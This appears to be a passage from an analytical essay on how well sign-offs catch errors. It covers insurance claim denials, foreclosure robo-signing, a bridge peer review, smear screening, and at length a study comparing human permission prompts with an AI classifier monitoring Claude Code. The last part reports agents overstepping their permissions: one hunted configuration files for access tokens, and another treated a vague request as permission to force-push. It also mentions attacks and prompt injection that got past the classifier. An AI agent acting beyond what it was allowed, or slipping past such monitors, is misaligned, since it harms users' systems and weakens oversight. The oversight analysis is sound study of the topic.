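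The bill sets no minimum time. All its time limits are maximums: five business days for an ordinary request, 72 hours for an urgent one, and 30 days when the patient has already had the treatment. An insurer can break the law by deciding too slowly, but no speed is unlawful in itself. A regulator would have to show that the professional didn't consider the required information, and the words "as applicable" give insurers room to argue that a patient's history did not matter. (European courts and regulators face a similar problem in deciding when human involvement in an automated decision is merely token.)

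A very short review time would be good evidence of a violation, since nobody can consider a medical history in 1.2 seconds. The bill lets regulators inspect the software, but it doesn't specifically require insurers to log when a doctor opened a record or for how long.

If regulators enforce the bill strictly, insurers may respond by denying fewer low-value claims rather than hiring dozens of doctors to read them. Drozd made a related point about the older California rule, writing that requiring a professional's review makes insurers more likely to pay more claims. A time-consuming review also limits how many denials an insurer can afford to issue, even if the reviewer never catches a mistake.

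### The foreclosure affidavits

In many US states a lender must go to court to repossess a home. It can often win without a trial by filing a sworn written statement, called an affidavit, of how much the borrower owes. The affidavit replaces a witness's testimony, so the signer must swear that they know the facts personally, normally from examining the loan records.

Jeffrey Stephan signed such affidavits for GMAC Mortgage, part of the company later called Ally Financial. He headed its "document execution" team of more than a dozen employees, according to Mother Jones (2010). The ABA Journal's *Ally Employee's Admission Could Pave Way to Nationwide Foreclosure Challenges* reported that his job was to check that the foreclosures were accurate and legally justified. In June 2010 Thomas Cox, a lawyer defending a homeowner in Maine, questioned him under oath, and Stephan admitted that he knew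 little about what was in the documents he signed. He testified to signing about 400 a day, according to International Business Times' *GMAC showed bad faith in Maine foreclosure*. Six months earlier, he had told lawyers in a Florida case that he signed about 10,000 a month. After his admission in Maine, Ally halted evictions in 23 states.

Employees at other mortgage servicers, the companies that collect payments and foreclose, also signed documents in bulk, as Stephan had. *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (2012), from the inspector general of the US housing department (HUD), covers its reviews of the five largest servicers of federally insured mortgages: Ally, Bank of America, Citi, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo. HuffPost reported that Wells Fargo employees signed up to 600 documents a day without trying to verify them. American Banker's *Government Reports Detail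 Pressure on Foreclosure Workers* reports that Citi employees signed 60 to 200 a day. Mortgage News Daily's *OIG Audit* describes a Bank of America manager who signed 67,908 documents in two years and notarised her own signature on two of them.

The table gives the most time each signer could have spent per document, assuming eight-hour days, 250 working days a year and no other duties. It includes the Cigna director for comparison.

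| Signer | Volume | Most time per item |
|---|---|---|
| Cigna medical director | 121,000 in two months | 9.5 seconds |
| Wells Fargo, busiest signers | 600 a day | 48 seconds |
| Stephan at GMAC | 400 a day | 72 seconds |
| Citi employees | 60 to 200 a day | 2.4 to 8 minutes |
| Bank of America manager | 67,908 in two years | 3.5 minutes |

A signer checking an affidavit properly would have to open the loan file, work out the missed payments, interest and fees, and compare the attached copies with the originals. If that takes 15 minutes, one person can check 32 affidavits in an eight-hour day, and Stephan signed more than twelve times as many. The least busy Citi employees may have had time for a quick check, but we can't tell from the figures whether they did one. One signer in the HUD audits spent only two to three minutes on each document and no more than two hours a day signing. She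 therefore signed at most 60 a day, and could have spent at least eight minutes on each if she had used the full working day.

Some of the affidavits would have been hard to verify however long the signer took. HUD's auditors reviewed 36 foreclosures at JPMorgan Chase, and the bank could document the amount owed in only four. In three of those four, the amount was wrong. An honest signer would have had to send most of those files back.

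The mortgage companies called the false affidavits a technical defect because, they said, the borrowers had stopped paying. That was probably true of most borrowers, but the affidavits also stated how much each one owed, and the Chase files offer limited evidence that those sums were unreliable.

### What the courts did

The Maine judge found that GMAC had acted in bad faith. Stephan had signed the affidavit in that case without reading it and without a notary present.

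Elsewhere, GMAC tried to repair its cases by filing new affidavits. In *GMAC Mortgage, LLC v. Jones* (2010), the Vermont Superior Court had already issued a foreclosure judgment based on Stephan's figures when GMAC filed an amended affidavit, conceding that the first "may not have been executed on personal knowledge". The next day the same judge dealt with an identical concession in *GMAC Mortgage, LLC v. McCarty* (2010), where GMAC's request for judgment was still pending.

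The empty signature in *Jones* had worked because the judge had no practical way to tell a careful affidavit from a careless one, since they look the same on paper. A lawyer on the other side exposed the problem, as with the invented citations in *Mata*, but many homeowners facing foreclosure don't have a lawyer.

In 2012 several large banks agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the Justice Department over their foreclosures (Common Dreams, 2012). Some of the banks' legal exposure came from federal mortgage insurance, which pays a lender after certain foreclosures. HUD's inspector general found that Wells Fargo employees had signed affidavits for all 21 loans in a sample without verifying the facts. Fourteen of those loans had ended in foreclosure and the transfer of the property to the government. At the time of the report, Wells Fargo was negotiating with the Justice Department over possible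 claims under the False Claims Act, the law that teaching hospitals had feared (HUD OIG, 2012).

### Whether the signatures held liability

The banks paid the $25 billion, which seems fair because they had set the pace of signing. Signers at Wells Fargo had warned managers that they could not handle the workload, and in 2008 the bank responded by cutting the time allowed for an affidavit from between five and seven days to one or two. Bank employees told HUD's investigators that managers had consented to the abuses and sometimes encouraged them.

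The banks owed money because of how they had run their foreclosures, and they would have owed the same amount if a different employee had signed every affidavit. An affidavit should make its signer unusually easy to hold liable, because lying under oath is a crime regardless of who employs the signer. But a mortgage clerk cannot repay thousands of homeowners and has no professional licence to lose.

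Cigna's medical directors have licences, so a medical board could in principle discipline them, but so far the lawsuits have been against the company. The plaintiffs in *Kisting-Leung* named two Cigna companies as defendants and no doctors. Cigna has the duty to follow the plan, and under SB 1120 the state penalizes the insurer. Cigna's liability doesn't depend on which director clicked to deny a claim, just as the banks' liability didn't depend on who signed the affidavits.

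These signatures therefore caught few errors, if any, and did little to settle who would be held responsible for them. The companies needed the signatures mainly in order to proceed. Cigna could not lawfully deny a claim on medical grounds without involving a doctor, and GMAC could not get its judgments without a sworn statement. Cigna has also used its doctors' approval as a defence, arguing that a physician's sign-off satisfies both the plan and the statute. If that argument succeeds, the signatures will have protected Cigna from liability.

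The signatures did help outsiders work out what had happened. Cox could question Stephan under oath because Stephan's name was on the affidavit, and anyone can calculate the 9.5 seconds because Cigna counted denials by director. The companies had the same numbers years earlier. US rules limit how many cervical smears one person may screen in a day. A similar limit on signatures would have made signing at those rates a violation in itself.

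## Reviews set up to find errors: a Florida bridge and cervical smear screening

Florida's transportation department requires an outside firm to recheck the design of any unusual bridge for mistakes. This review failed at Florida International University in Miami, where a footbridge fell onto a busy road on 15 March 2018 and killed six people. US rules for reading cervical smears also exist to catch mistakes, but they include several ways of finding out how many the readers miss.

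### The joint at the north end

The bridge was a concrete truss, with a walking deck below and a canopy above, joined by a single row of slanting and upright members. At the north end of the 174-foot main span, a diagonal called member 11 met the deck at about 32 degrees, so it pushed both down on the deck and along it, towards the end of the bridge. If the joint couldn't resist the push along the deck, the foot of the diagonal would slide off the end, and there was no second row of members to hold the span up.

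The joint gave way five days after the crew moved the span into place. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, reported that the designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, had made two mistakes in its calculations for the joint (*Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street*, 2019).

FIGG underestimated the push by nearly half. One of its computer models calculated a push of 1,990 kips (a kip is 1,000 pounds of force), but FIGG designed the joint for 978 kips, relying mainly on other models. The investigators could not determine why FIGG ignored the higher figure.

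FIGG also overestimated the joint's strength. The joint resisted sliding partly through steel bars that crossed it and partly through friction, which increases when the diagonal presses down harder. With the values FIGG used, the standard formula reduces to:

resistance = 0.9 × (steel area × steel strength + downward force)

The bars contributed 4.8 square inches × 60 kips per square inch, or 288 kips. FIGG put the downward force at 1,233 kips, for a total resistance of 1,369 kips. It calculated that force by multiplying the bridge's weight by 1.25, as designers do when they want to be cautious about how much a structure must carry. But extra weight made this joint look stronger, so the multiplier made the estimate less cautious. FIGG also counted the weight of pedestrians, who would not always be there. When the Federal Highway Administration redid the calculation after the collapse, it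 put the downward force at 967 kips.

| | FIGG's design | Federal check |
|---|---|---|
| Push along the deck | 978 kips | about 1,830 kips |
| Resistance of the joint | 1,369 kips | 1,130 kips |
| Push as a share of resistance | 71% | 162% |

These figures include safety margins, so a joint at 162% doesn't necessarily fail at once. The bridge's joint needed nearly four times as much steel, according to the federal figures.

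### What Louis Berger checked

Florida's manual describes the peer review as a "comprehensive, thorough independent verification" of the design. The reviewer must use different software and methods from the designer's and have no other part in the project. FIGG had planned for another of its own offices to do the review. In June 2016 the state told FIGG that it needed an outside firm, which FIGG had not budgeted for.

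Louis Berger, a New Jersey engineering firm, bid $110,000, and two other firms bid $85,000 and $63,000. Louis Berger then agreed to do the same work for $61,000, in seven weeks instead of ten. The builder, MCM, paid for the review, but the designer had chosen its own reviewer and negotiated the price, which is a poor way to get an independent opinion.

Louis Berger's engineer modelled the finished bridge as a single structure and calculated the forces in its members. He did not check the joints or the stages of construction. When the bridge fell, it was still a single span on two supports, without the tower and second span that would have helped hold the north end. He told investigators that he had suggested analysing the joints, but the budget and time for this were "not agreed upon with the designer." The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had revised the contract to leave the joints out.

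In *Investigation of March 15, 2018 Pedestrian Bridge Collapse at Florida International University*, a report for the federal workplace safety agency, Ayub (2019) wrote that omitting the construction stages from the review violated Florida's requirements. The NTSB agreed that the applicable design codes required the reviewer to consider those stages. But it noted that the state's manual did not specifically require a check of every joint, and recommended adding that requirement.

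As the engineer said, a full analysis of each stage would have taken much longer, but a rough check of this joint would have been quick for anyone who had already calculated the force in the diagonal. The higher of FIGG's modeled values for that force was 2,341 kips. Multiplying by the cosine of the angle, 0.85, gives a push along the deck of 1,990 kips, well above even the 1,369 kips that FIGG thought the joint could resist. The model was of the finished bridge, where the tower and second span would have taken some of the push, so the result would not have proved that the joint was too weak, but it would have been a very good reason to look more closely.

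### How the certificate outlived the review

Louis Berger sent the university three signed and sealed letters, covering the foundations, the supports and, on 10 February 2017, the span. In them the engineer certified that the plans "have been verified by independent review" and complied with state and federal requirements. The wording did not show whether he had checked every joint at every stage or only modelled the finished bridge.

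The reviewer's comments might have revealed more. Florida's procedure called for a list of them, with the designer's answers, when the plans were 90% complete. The state let FIGG and the builder submit the plans for the span without that list, and told investigators after the collapse that the final certificate had met the intent of the earlier step. The state had accepted the certificate in place of a record of the review until November 2017, nine months after the last certificate, when it asked for the comments.

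Louis Berger was not qualified to do the work. In 2013, the state had rejected its application to work on complex concrete bridges because it lacked engineers with the required experience. But the state's website mistakenly listed the firm as qualified, and Louis Berger assured FIGG that the listing was right. Neither FIGG nor the state checked the state's records. According to GlobeSt (2019), the firm lost its qualification for less complex bridges in December 2016, two months before it certified the span.

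The certificate was still on file when cracks appeared at the north joint in February 2018, as soon as the span had to support its own weight. They grew to more than 40 times the width engineers usually accept. On the morning of the collapse, FIGG's lead engineer told the other firms that the cracks were not a safety concern. He planned to retighten steel rods inside member 11 that the crew had loosened after moving the span.

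The approved plans did not include retightening the rods. The construction inspection firm later said that someone at the meeting had asked for a peer review of the repair. FIGG's engineer thought the repair didn't need one because it would return the bridge to an earlier condition rather than change the design. The NTSB rejected this, because retightening the rods could not restore a joint that had already cracked and shifted. It concluded that the repair needed its own independent review and its own seal. Tightening the rods pushed the joint outwards about 1.6 times as hard as it clamped the joint down. The joint failed during the work, while six lanes of the road below were still open.

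A design approval from February 2017 could not sensibly cover a repair that FIGG devised 13 months later. The state's rules required a new review when the design changed, but the designer could decide that nothing had changed.

### Who paid for the bridge

Ten injured people and the families of the dead shared a $103 million settlement, according to CBS Miami's *FIU Bridge Collapse Victims To Share $103 Million Settlement*. Louis Berger declined to settle with the family of Brandon Brownfield, who died in his car. In 2021 a judge ruled that the family could seek punitive damages. She cited the firm's approval of plans it knew it was not qualified to review and the involvement of only one reviewer, which she called "reckless indifference to the rights of others", according to Miami New Times' *What the FIU Bridge Collapse Trial Can Tell Us About Surfside*. The firm then settled confidentially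 weeks before trial, according to NBC 6's *Family of FIU Bridge Collapse Victim Settles Suit Against Engineering Firm*.

The builder also sued Louis Berger over the review (The Real Deal, 2020). The federal government suspended FIGG from federally funded projects in July 2020 and proposed barring it for ten years, according to Construction Dive.

The peer review's stated purpose was to catch errors, but it also made the reviewer liable. Although Louis Berger designed no part of the bridge, it exposed itself to a claim for punitive damages by certifying the plans. It left the joints unchecked even though its potential losses were always far larger than its $61,000 fee.

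### A hundred slides a day

It would be hard to measure how often bridge reviewers catch errors, because a reviewer might see only one potentially fatal error in a whole career. Laboratories that read cervical smears have many more cases to count. In these laboratories, specialists called cytotechnologists examine samples of cells from the cervix under a microscope, looking for changes that could lead to cancer. In the US, a cytotechnologist can generally pass a slide as negative without a doctor looking at it.

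Congress tightened the law in 1988, after press reports that overworked laboratory staff were missing cancers. The resulting rules, now section 493.1274 of the federal health regulations, bar anyone from examining more than 100 slides in 24 hours. The limit applies to a person's total across all the laboratories where they work.

The cap of 100 slides in an eight-hour day allows 4.8 minutes for each, whereas Cigna's busiest medical director had at most 9.5 seconds per claim. Regulators can enforce the cap by counting slides, without establishing how carefully anyone looked at them. According to official guidance, not everyone can read 100 slides accurately. Laboratories may not use the cap as a target and must set a limit for each cytotechnologist, based partly on how often a supervisor disagrees with that person's readings.

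### What rereading one slide in ten finds

A laboratory must also have a second qualified person reread at least 10% of the slides that cytotechnologists pass as negative, before it reports those results. The sample must include slides from some patients with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer. A laboratory with only one person is exempt.

The value of this check depends on how rare the errors are. *Patterns of cervical cytological abnormalities* puts the share of US smears with any abnormality at 4.3%, and the share with precancerous changes at 0.5%. Suppose, then, that a cytotechnologist reads 10,000 slides, of which 50 show precancerous changes, and misses ten of them. About 9,570 slides pass as negative, and a second person rereads 957 of these, chosen at random. If the second person also catches 80% of the lesions, the expected number found is:

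10 missed cases × 10% reread × 80% caught = 0.8

Nearly ten full days of extra reading raise the laboratory's overall catch rate from 80% to 81.6%. The second reader has a 43% chance of finding none of the ten missed cases. Including more high-risk patients would improve these numbers, but the check would still miss most errors.

Rereading is also weak at its other purpose, identifying careless cytotechnologists. A careful one might miss 10% of precancerous slides and a careless one 30%. If each reads 10,000 slides, which takes at least 100 working days, then on the same assumptions rereading has a 34% chance of exposing at least one of the careful person's misses and a 29% chance of exposing none of the careless person's. A supervisor who relied on this result alone could easily rank the careless person above the careful one.

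When a patient's smear shows a high-grade lesion or cancer, the laboratory must re-examine any negative slides it still has from her previous five years, which are a better place to look for old mistakes. *Histology Verification Demonstrates That Biospectroscopy Analysis of Cervical Cytology Identifies Underlying Disease* cites an English review of 3,759 slides that laboratories had originally classed as normal, all from women who later had cervical cancer. On review, only 45% were normal, while 23% showed high-grade changes, 21% showed milder ones, and 11% were inadequate samples.

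The first reader had missed abnormalities in 44% of those slides, compared with about 0.1% of the negative slides in the invented laboratory. Hindsight may explain some of the difference, because a reviewer who knows that a patient developed cancer will look harder and judge doubtful cells more severely. The look-back comes too late to prevent the original error, but it can identify a cytotechnologist whose other recent slides need checking.

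### Missing what is rare

The calculation above assumed that both readers catch 80% of lesions, however rare they are. In experiments, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original result by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, whose participants missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one and 30% when 1% did.

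Professionals are susceptible too. In a 2011 experiment, specialists in cervical screening judged photographs of cells. A group in Boston missed 17% of the abnormal images when half the images were abnormal, and 30% when only a few per cent were. For a group in South Wales, the miss rate rose from 27% to 42%. The groups saw different images, so the numbers don't show that either was better. In the invented example earlier, a reviewer's catch rate fell from 80% to 60% as an AI agent's errors became rarer. The Boston group's catch rate fell from 83% to 70%, even though the specialists had no machine to trust.

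In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether people behave differently when real patients depend on them. They added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary work over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary work and 12% in the session. Because the cancers were the same, the difficulty of the images can't explain the difference. The radiologists may also have concentrated harder during the session, which would be another reason not to judge their daily work by a test.

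This makes rereading negative slides look even less effective. In the invented laboratory, the second reader is searching for roughly one missed lesion in 957 slides, so an 80% catch rate is probably optimistic.

It also limits what laboratories can learn from the proficiency tests that people who read smears must take. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Cytology; gynecologic examinations*, the tests use sets of 10 or 20 glass slides. Even one precancerous slide in a set of ten is 20 times the ordinary rate, and the person knows it is a test. Someone who passes can recognise a lesion, but may still overlook one late in an ordinary working day. If a laboratory doesn't comply with the testing requirements, regulators can stop it from reading smears or suspend its Medicare and Medicaid payments for them.

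More time doesn't seem to solve the problem either. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several remedies that failed in earlier experiments. Forcing people to wait before answering did not eliminate the effect, and neither did using an eye tracker to show them which parts of the image they had missed. Filming them improved detection overall, but they still did worse when targets were rare. The cap of 100 slides prevents the worst haste, but even with nearly five minutes per slide, a cytotechnologist is still searching for abnormal cells that are rarely present.

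*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when the reward for finding them was larger. Frequency had a stronger influence than reward when the two favoured different targets.

### Planted test items

A more promising remedy is to plant test cases with known answers. Many countries require this at airports, where a system called Threat Image Projection inserts a picture of a gun or explosive into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly scores fall below the standard have to take remedial training.

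Becker and colleagues tested whether planting also makes people better at finding real targets. They had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. Adding 50 displays with known answers and telling the students whether they had been right improved detection on the ordinary displays. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. Scattering the planted displays through the task worked about as well as presenting them in one block.

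In another experiment, students searched for both Ts and Os, and the benefit depended on how often the researchers planted each letter. An airport that plants mostly guns may therefore do little to help its screeners find explosives. Eye-tracking suggested that the benefit came from students' attention going more readily to items resembling the planted target, not from students inspecting more items.

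Other experiments have had mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, but these also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people screen.

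Planting slides with known lesions helps measure the catch rate even if it doesn't improve anyone's performance. Suppose the invented laboratory mixes 50 such slides into the 10,000, and the cytotechnologist finds 40. The estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. This takes 50 extra readings, whereas rereading took 957 and found, on average, less than one missed case. The planted slides have to look like ordinary work. They also raise the share of precancerous slides from 0.5% to about 1%, which may make the measured rate slightly too high.

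A similar test might work for bridge reviews. A state could put a known error, such as an undersized joint, into a copy of the plans and see whether the reviewer reported it. Someone would have to make sure the builder never received that copy.

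## Approving the actions of AI agents: the Claude Code study

The AI company Anthropic ran a planted-error test of this kind on people who were approving the actions of Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software on a programmer's computer. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one ordinary permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and about six in seven people approved it. Anthropic published the result in August 2026. A week later, it replaced human approval with a second AI model as the normal check on the agent.

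### How a permission prompt works

Claude Code works in a loop. The model proposes an action, the program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which proposes the next action. Many of these actions are shell commands, which can do almost anything the programmer could do at the keyboard, from running a test to wiping a disk.

According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code in Manual mode asks the user for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Reading files inside the project needs no approval. Users can also write rules in advance. An allow rule lets matching commands run without a prompt, an ask rule prevents automatic approval, and a deny rule blocks the command in every mode.

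Approving the prompt is a sign-off in the strict sense, since the command can't run without it. The user also has full power to refuse and can stop a command with one keystroke, whereas the technician who questioned the Hyatt walkways could not delay the drawings. Time and evidence are more limited, because the user sees one command at a time, usually while thinking about something else, and may face dozens or hundreds in a day.

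### The classifier

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team subscriptions (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Users can still switch to Manual mode. The change showed considerably more confidence in the feature than Anthropic's earlier *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which announced it as a research preview and recommended using it in isolated environments.

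In auto mode a second model, called the classifier, judges actions in the user's place. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, written before the default changed, actions that can't alter anything, such as searching a file, skip the classifier. Edits to files inside the project also skip it, because the user can review them later. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands and anything that uses the internet.

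The classifier first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it blocks the action, it looks again more slowly and reasons about the case. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions. The quick pass wrongly blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, but the two passes together blocked only 0.4%. The second look also has a cost, because it releases some dangerous actions that the first had stopped. On 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, the share that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. (With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.)

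The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. A person who relies on the agent's summary lacks this protection. However, the classifier and the agent are both models from the same company, so they may miss some of the same problems.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the program goes back to manual approval. If there is no user to ask, it stops.

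One of the cases Anthropic adapted from its incident log closely resembles the PocketOS deletion. An agent hit a login error and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other access tokens. The classifier is supposed to block that search. Blocking it at PocketOS would have stopped the agent before it had the means to delete the database.

### What the testers did

For the experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work on a coding task in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Each saw one planted command. Approving it did no damage, because the researchers had changed only the text on the screen.

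The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

People also stopped a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like the low-prevalence effect found in smear readers and radiologists, since someone who has approved 50 harmless commands has good reason to expect the next to be harmless too. The drop was much steeper than among the Boston smear readers, probably in part because looking for abnormal cells was the smear readers' whole task, while the testers were trying to get code written and the prompts interrupted them.

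Anthropic does not report whether it chose the position of the planted command at random. If it didn't, some of the drop might have occurred because the people who had already answered 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest all along.

However, fatigue can't explain why, even near the start of a session, about five in six testers approved a command that Anthropic describes as clearly dangerous. Shorter sessions would therefore help only a little.

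### What a person adds to the classifier

It would be natural to keep both checks, on the theory that a person will catch some of what the classifier misses. Anthropic reports enough to work out how often that happened. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused six that the classifier allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
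|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier and the people together caught 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%. The classifier alone caught 89.0%, so the people added about half a percentage point.

People refused six of the 116 dangerous commands that got past the classifier, or 5%. If they were equally likely to notice any dangerous command, they would have refused about 16, based on their overall catch rate of 13.6%. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. Evidently, the commands the classifier missed tended to look harmless to people too, and a second reviewer helps much less when both reviewers miss the same things.

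The time needed for each of those few extra catches depends on how rare dangerous commands are. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. A person who reviews every command would add one catch for roughly every 175 dangerous commands, or about 175,000 prompts. At five seconds each, that is more than 240 hours, or six weeks of full-time work. The review could still be worth six weeks if the catch saved a production database, but almost any other use of that time would probably save more.

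A real second reviewer might do even worse than the testers. The reviewer would know that the classifier had already passed each command, which invites automation bias, and would find it harder to stay alert because most of the dangerous commands would already be gone. But the testers answered a stream of routine prompts. Someone who saw only a handful of important commands could spend several minutes on each, and the experiment doesn't show how many dangerous ones that person would catch.

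Adding the classifier to a person's review is a different matter. It would have raised the number of commands caught from 143 to 943.

A company might also want the second approval so that someone holds liability. It would then have a named approver for each of the 110 commands in the table that the classifier allowed and a person then approved, whatever the legal effect of that, but the commands would still have run.

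The fallback to manual approval is a more promising use of people. A user who sees a prompt only after three blocks in a row has not recently clicked through 50 harmless ones, and the action is far more likely than usual to be bad. Both should make the user more alert. But the user may have been away for hours while the agent worked, and may have little idea what it was trying to do. Anthropic has not published a catch rate for these prompts.

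### How far the experiment carries

The testers had nothing of their own at stake, since they were not working in their own code and no customer would have lost data if they were wrong. A programmer who sees the name of the company's live database in a command may well stop and reread the command. The testers were also less likely to know what was normal, because the project was unfamiliar to them.

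Participants knew the experiment was an evaluation, which should also have made them more careful than usual. Radiologists, for example, missed far fewer cancers in a test session than in their daily work. The planted command also had nothing to do with the task, so it should have stood out to anyone reading closely.

These effects work in opposite directions, and it is hard to say which is stronger. But the classifier's catch rate was more than six times the testers'. Even if programmers working on their own projects caught dangerous commands at three times the testers' rate, they would catch about 41% of them, less than half of what the classifier caught.

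A more serious problem is the type of mistake that Anthropic planted. A classifier should be good at blocking a clearly dangerous command that nobody asked for. When Anthropic examined the real cases that its classifier had missed, it found that the classifier had usually identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. In one example, the user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed change to shared code, without mentioning force-pushing, which overwrites the code's history. The classifier treated the request as permission to force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

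A user has an advantage over the classifier because they know what they meant. The testers could hardly use this advantage, since the task was not theirs and the planted command was bad whatever the user meant. The experiment therefore compared people with the classifier on the kind of case where the classifier is strongest. A useful follow-up would repeat the test with commands that are dangerous only because the user didn't intend them.

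There is some evidence that people catch such mistakes in their own work. Anthropic took some of its 52 real cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action, so in those sessions the permission prompt worked as intended. These cases don't show how often employees catch such mistakes, because nobody knows how many similar actions they approved without anyone noticing afterwards.

The experiment also leaves out false alarms. A reviewer who refused every command would have scored 100%, and Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. The classifier's 0.4% false-alarm rate comes from the earlier test on different data. At Gusto, one of the companies using auto mode, about 10% of sessions still included at least one block.

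Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to prefer a result that favored auto mode. It reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. An outside vendor recruited the testers and recorded their answers, which reduces the risk of bias, but Anthropic designed the comparison and chose what to publish.

### Approvals in ordinary use

Outside the experiment, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported earlier. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click by reflex, which is plausible, but the figure can't prove it. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. One can infer very little about the catch rate from an approval rate without knowing how many requests were bad, which is why the planted command was useful.

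Before starting work, Claude Code can also present a plan describing what it intends to do. Users reject 39% of these plans, though the same people almost never refuse a command, so they apparently do read the plans. A plan arrives once, in ordinary language, and the user has a definite opinion on the subject. A rejected plan isn't necessarily a caught error, since often the user probably just wanted something else.

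Reviewing an agent's plan can't replace reviewing its actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper that reviews research on oversight, warns that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. But the plan won't include a deletion that the agent decides on halfway through a job, when something goes wrong.

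Many users had stopped reviewing commands before Anthropic changed the default. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed anything run through a general programming language such as Python, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether. Some of those sessions may have run in isolated environments where an agent could do little harm, but in the others, users had no prompts to review. For these users, auto mode added a check.

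Anthropic also compared harm in real use under manual approval and auto mode. Its safety systems had flagged the sessions, which were from May and June 2026 and came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session for how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained an unrequested action at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

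This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose 63 out of 100,000 sessions in each mode did serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,600 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though neither mode was safer. Nothing suggests this happened, but to rule it out Anthropic would have to publish the number of flagged sessions and the total number of sessions in each mode.

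### Outside tests, and the advice on production systems

Other organisations have tested the classifier, with mixed results. Anthropic commissioned two of the tests, from the safety company Apollo Research and from Trajectory Labs. Apollo found attacks that got past the classifier, and after Anthropic made changes, the classifier stopped more of them but not all. Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file, and none of its attacks succeeded against current models in auto mode. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test, used tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. It found a miss rate well above the 17% that Anthropic had reported, particularly because edits to project files skip the classifier. Anthropic excluded those edits on purpose because the user can review them later,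 so catching errors in them depends on somebody actually doing that review.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He points out that it still let through 11% of the planted commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection.

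Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves, rather than use auto mode, for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. At first sight, this advice seems to conflict with the human catch rate of 13.6% that Anthropic has just reported, because it relies on people to spot dangerous commands where a missed one could do the most harm.

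The advice makes more sense if a careful review differs from an average click. Anthropic had said earlier that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. A person about to change a live system can set aside half an hour, look up what the command does and ask a colleague. They also have knowledge of the system that the classifier lacks. None of this applies to a tester on their fiftieth prompt. But nobody has measured the catch rate of careful reviewers, so the advice relies on judgment. It also relies on the user recognising that a change is high-stakes before making it, which they may not do when the task seems ordinary, as with the PocketOS agent, which was doing a routine job in a test environment.

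A user can leave auto mode on and still decide personally whether to approve the few commands that touch production. If ask rules match those commands, the classifier can't approve them, because no mode automatically approves a command that matches an ask rule.

### The analysts who followed the agent

A reviewer can in principle find out whether a command to delete a volume is right or wrong. But much of what people approve from AI agents is a matter of judgment, on which two competent professionals might disagree. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) summarises a trial of this kind of approval that the company published in October 2026.

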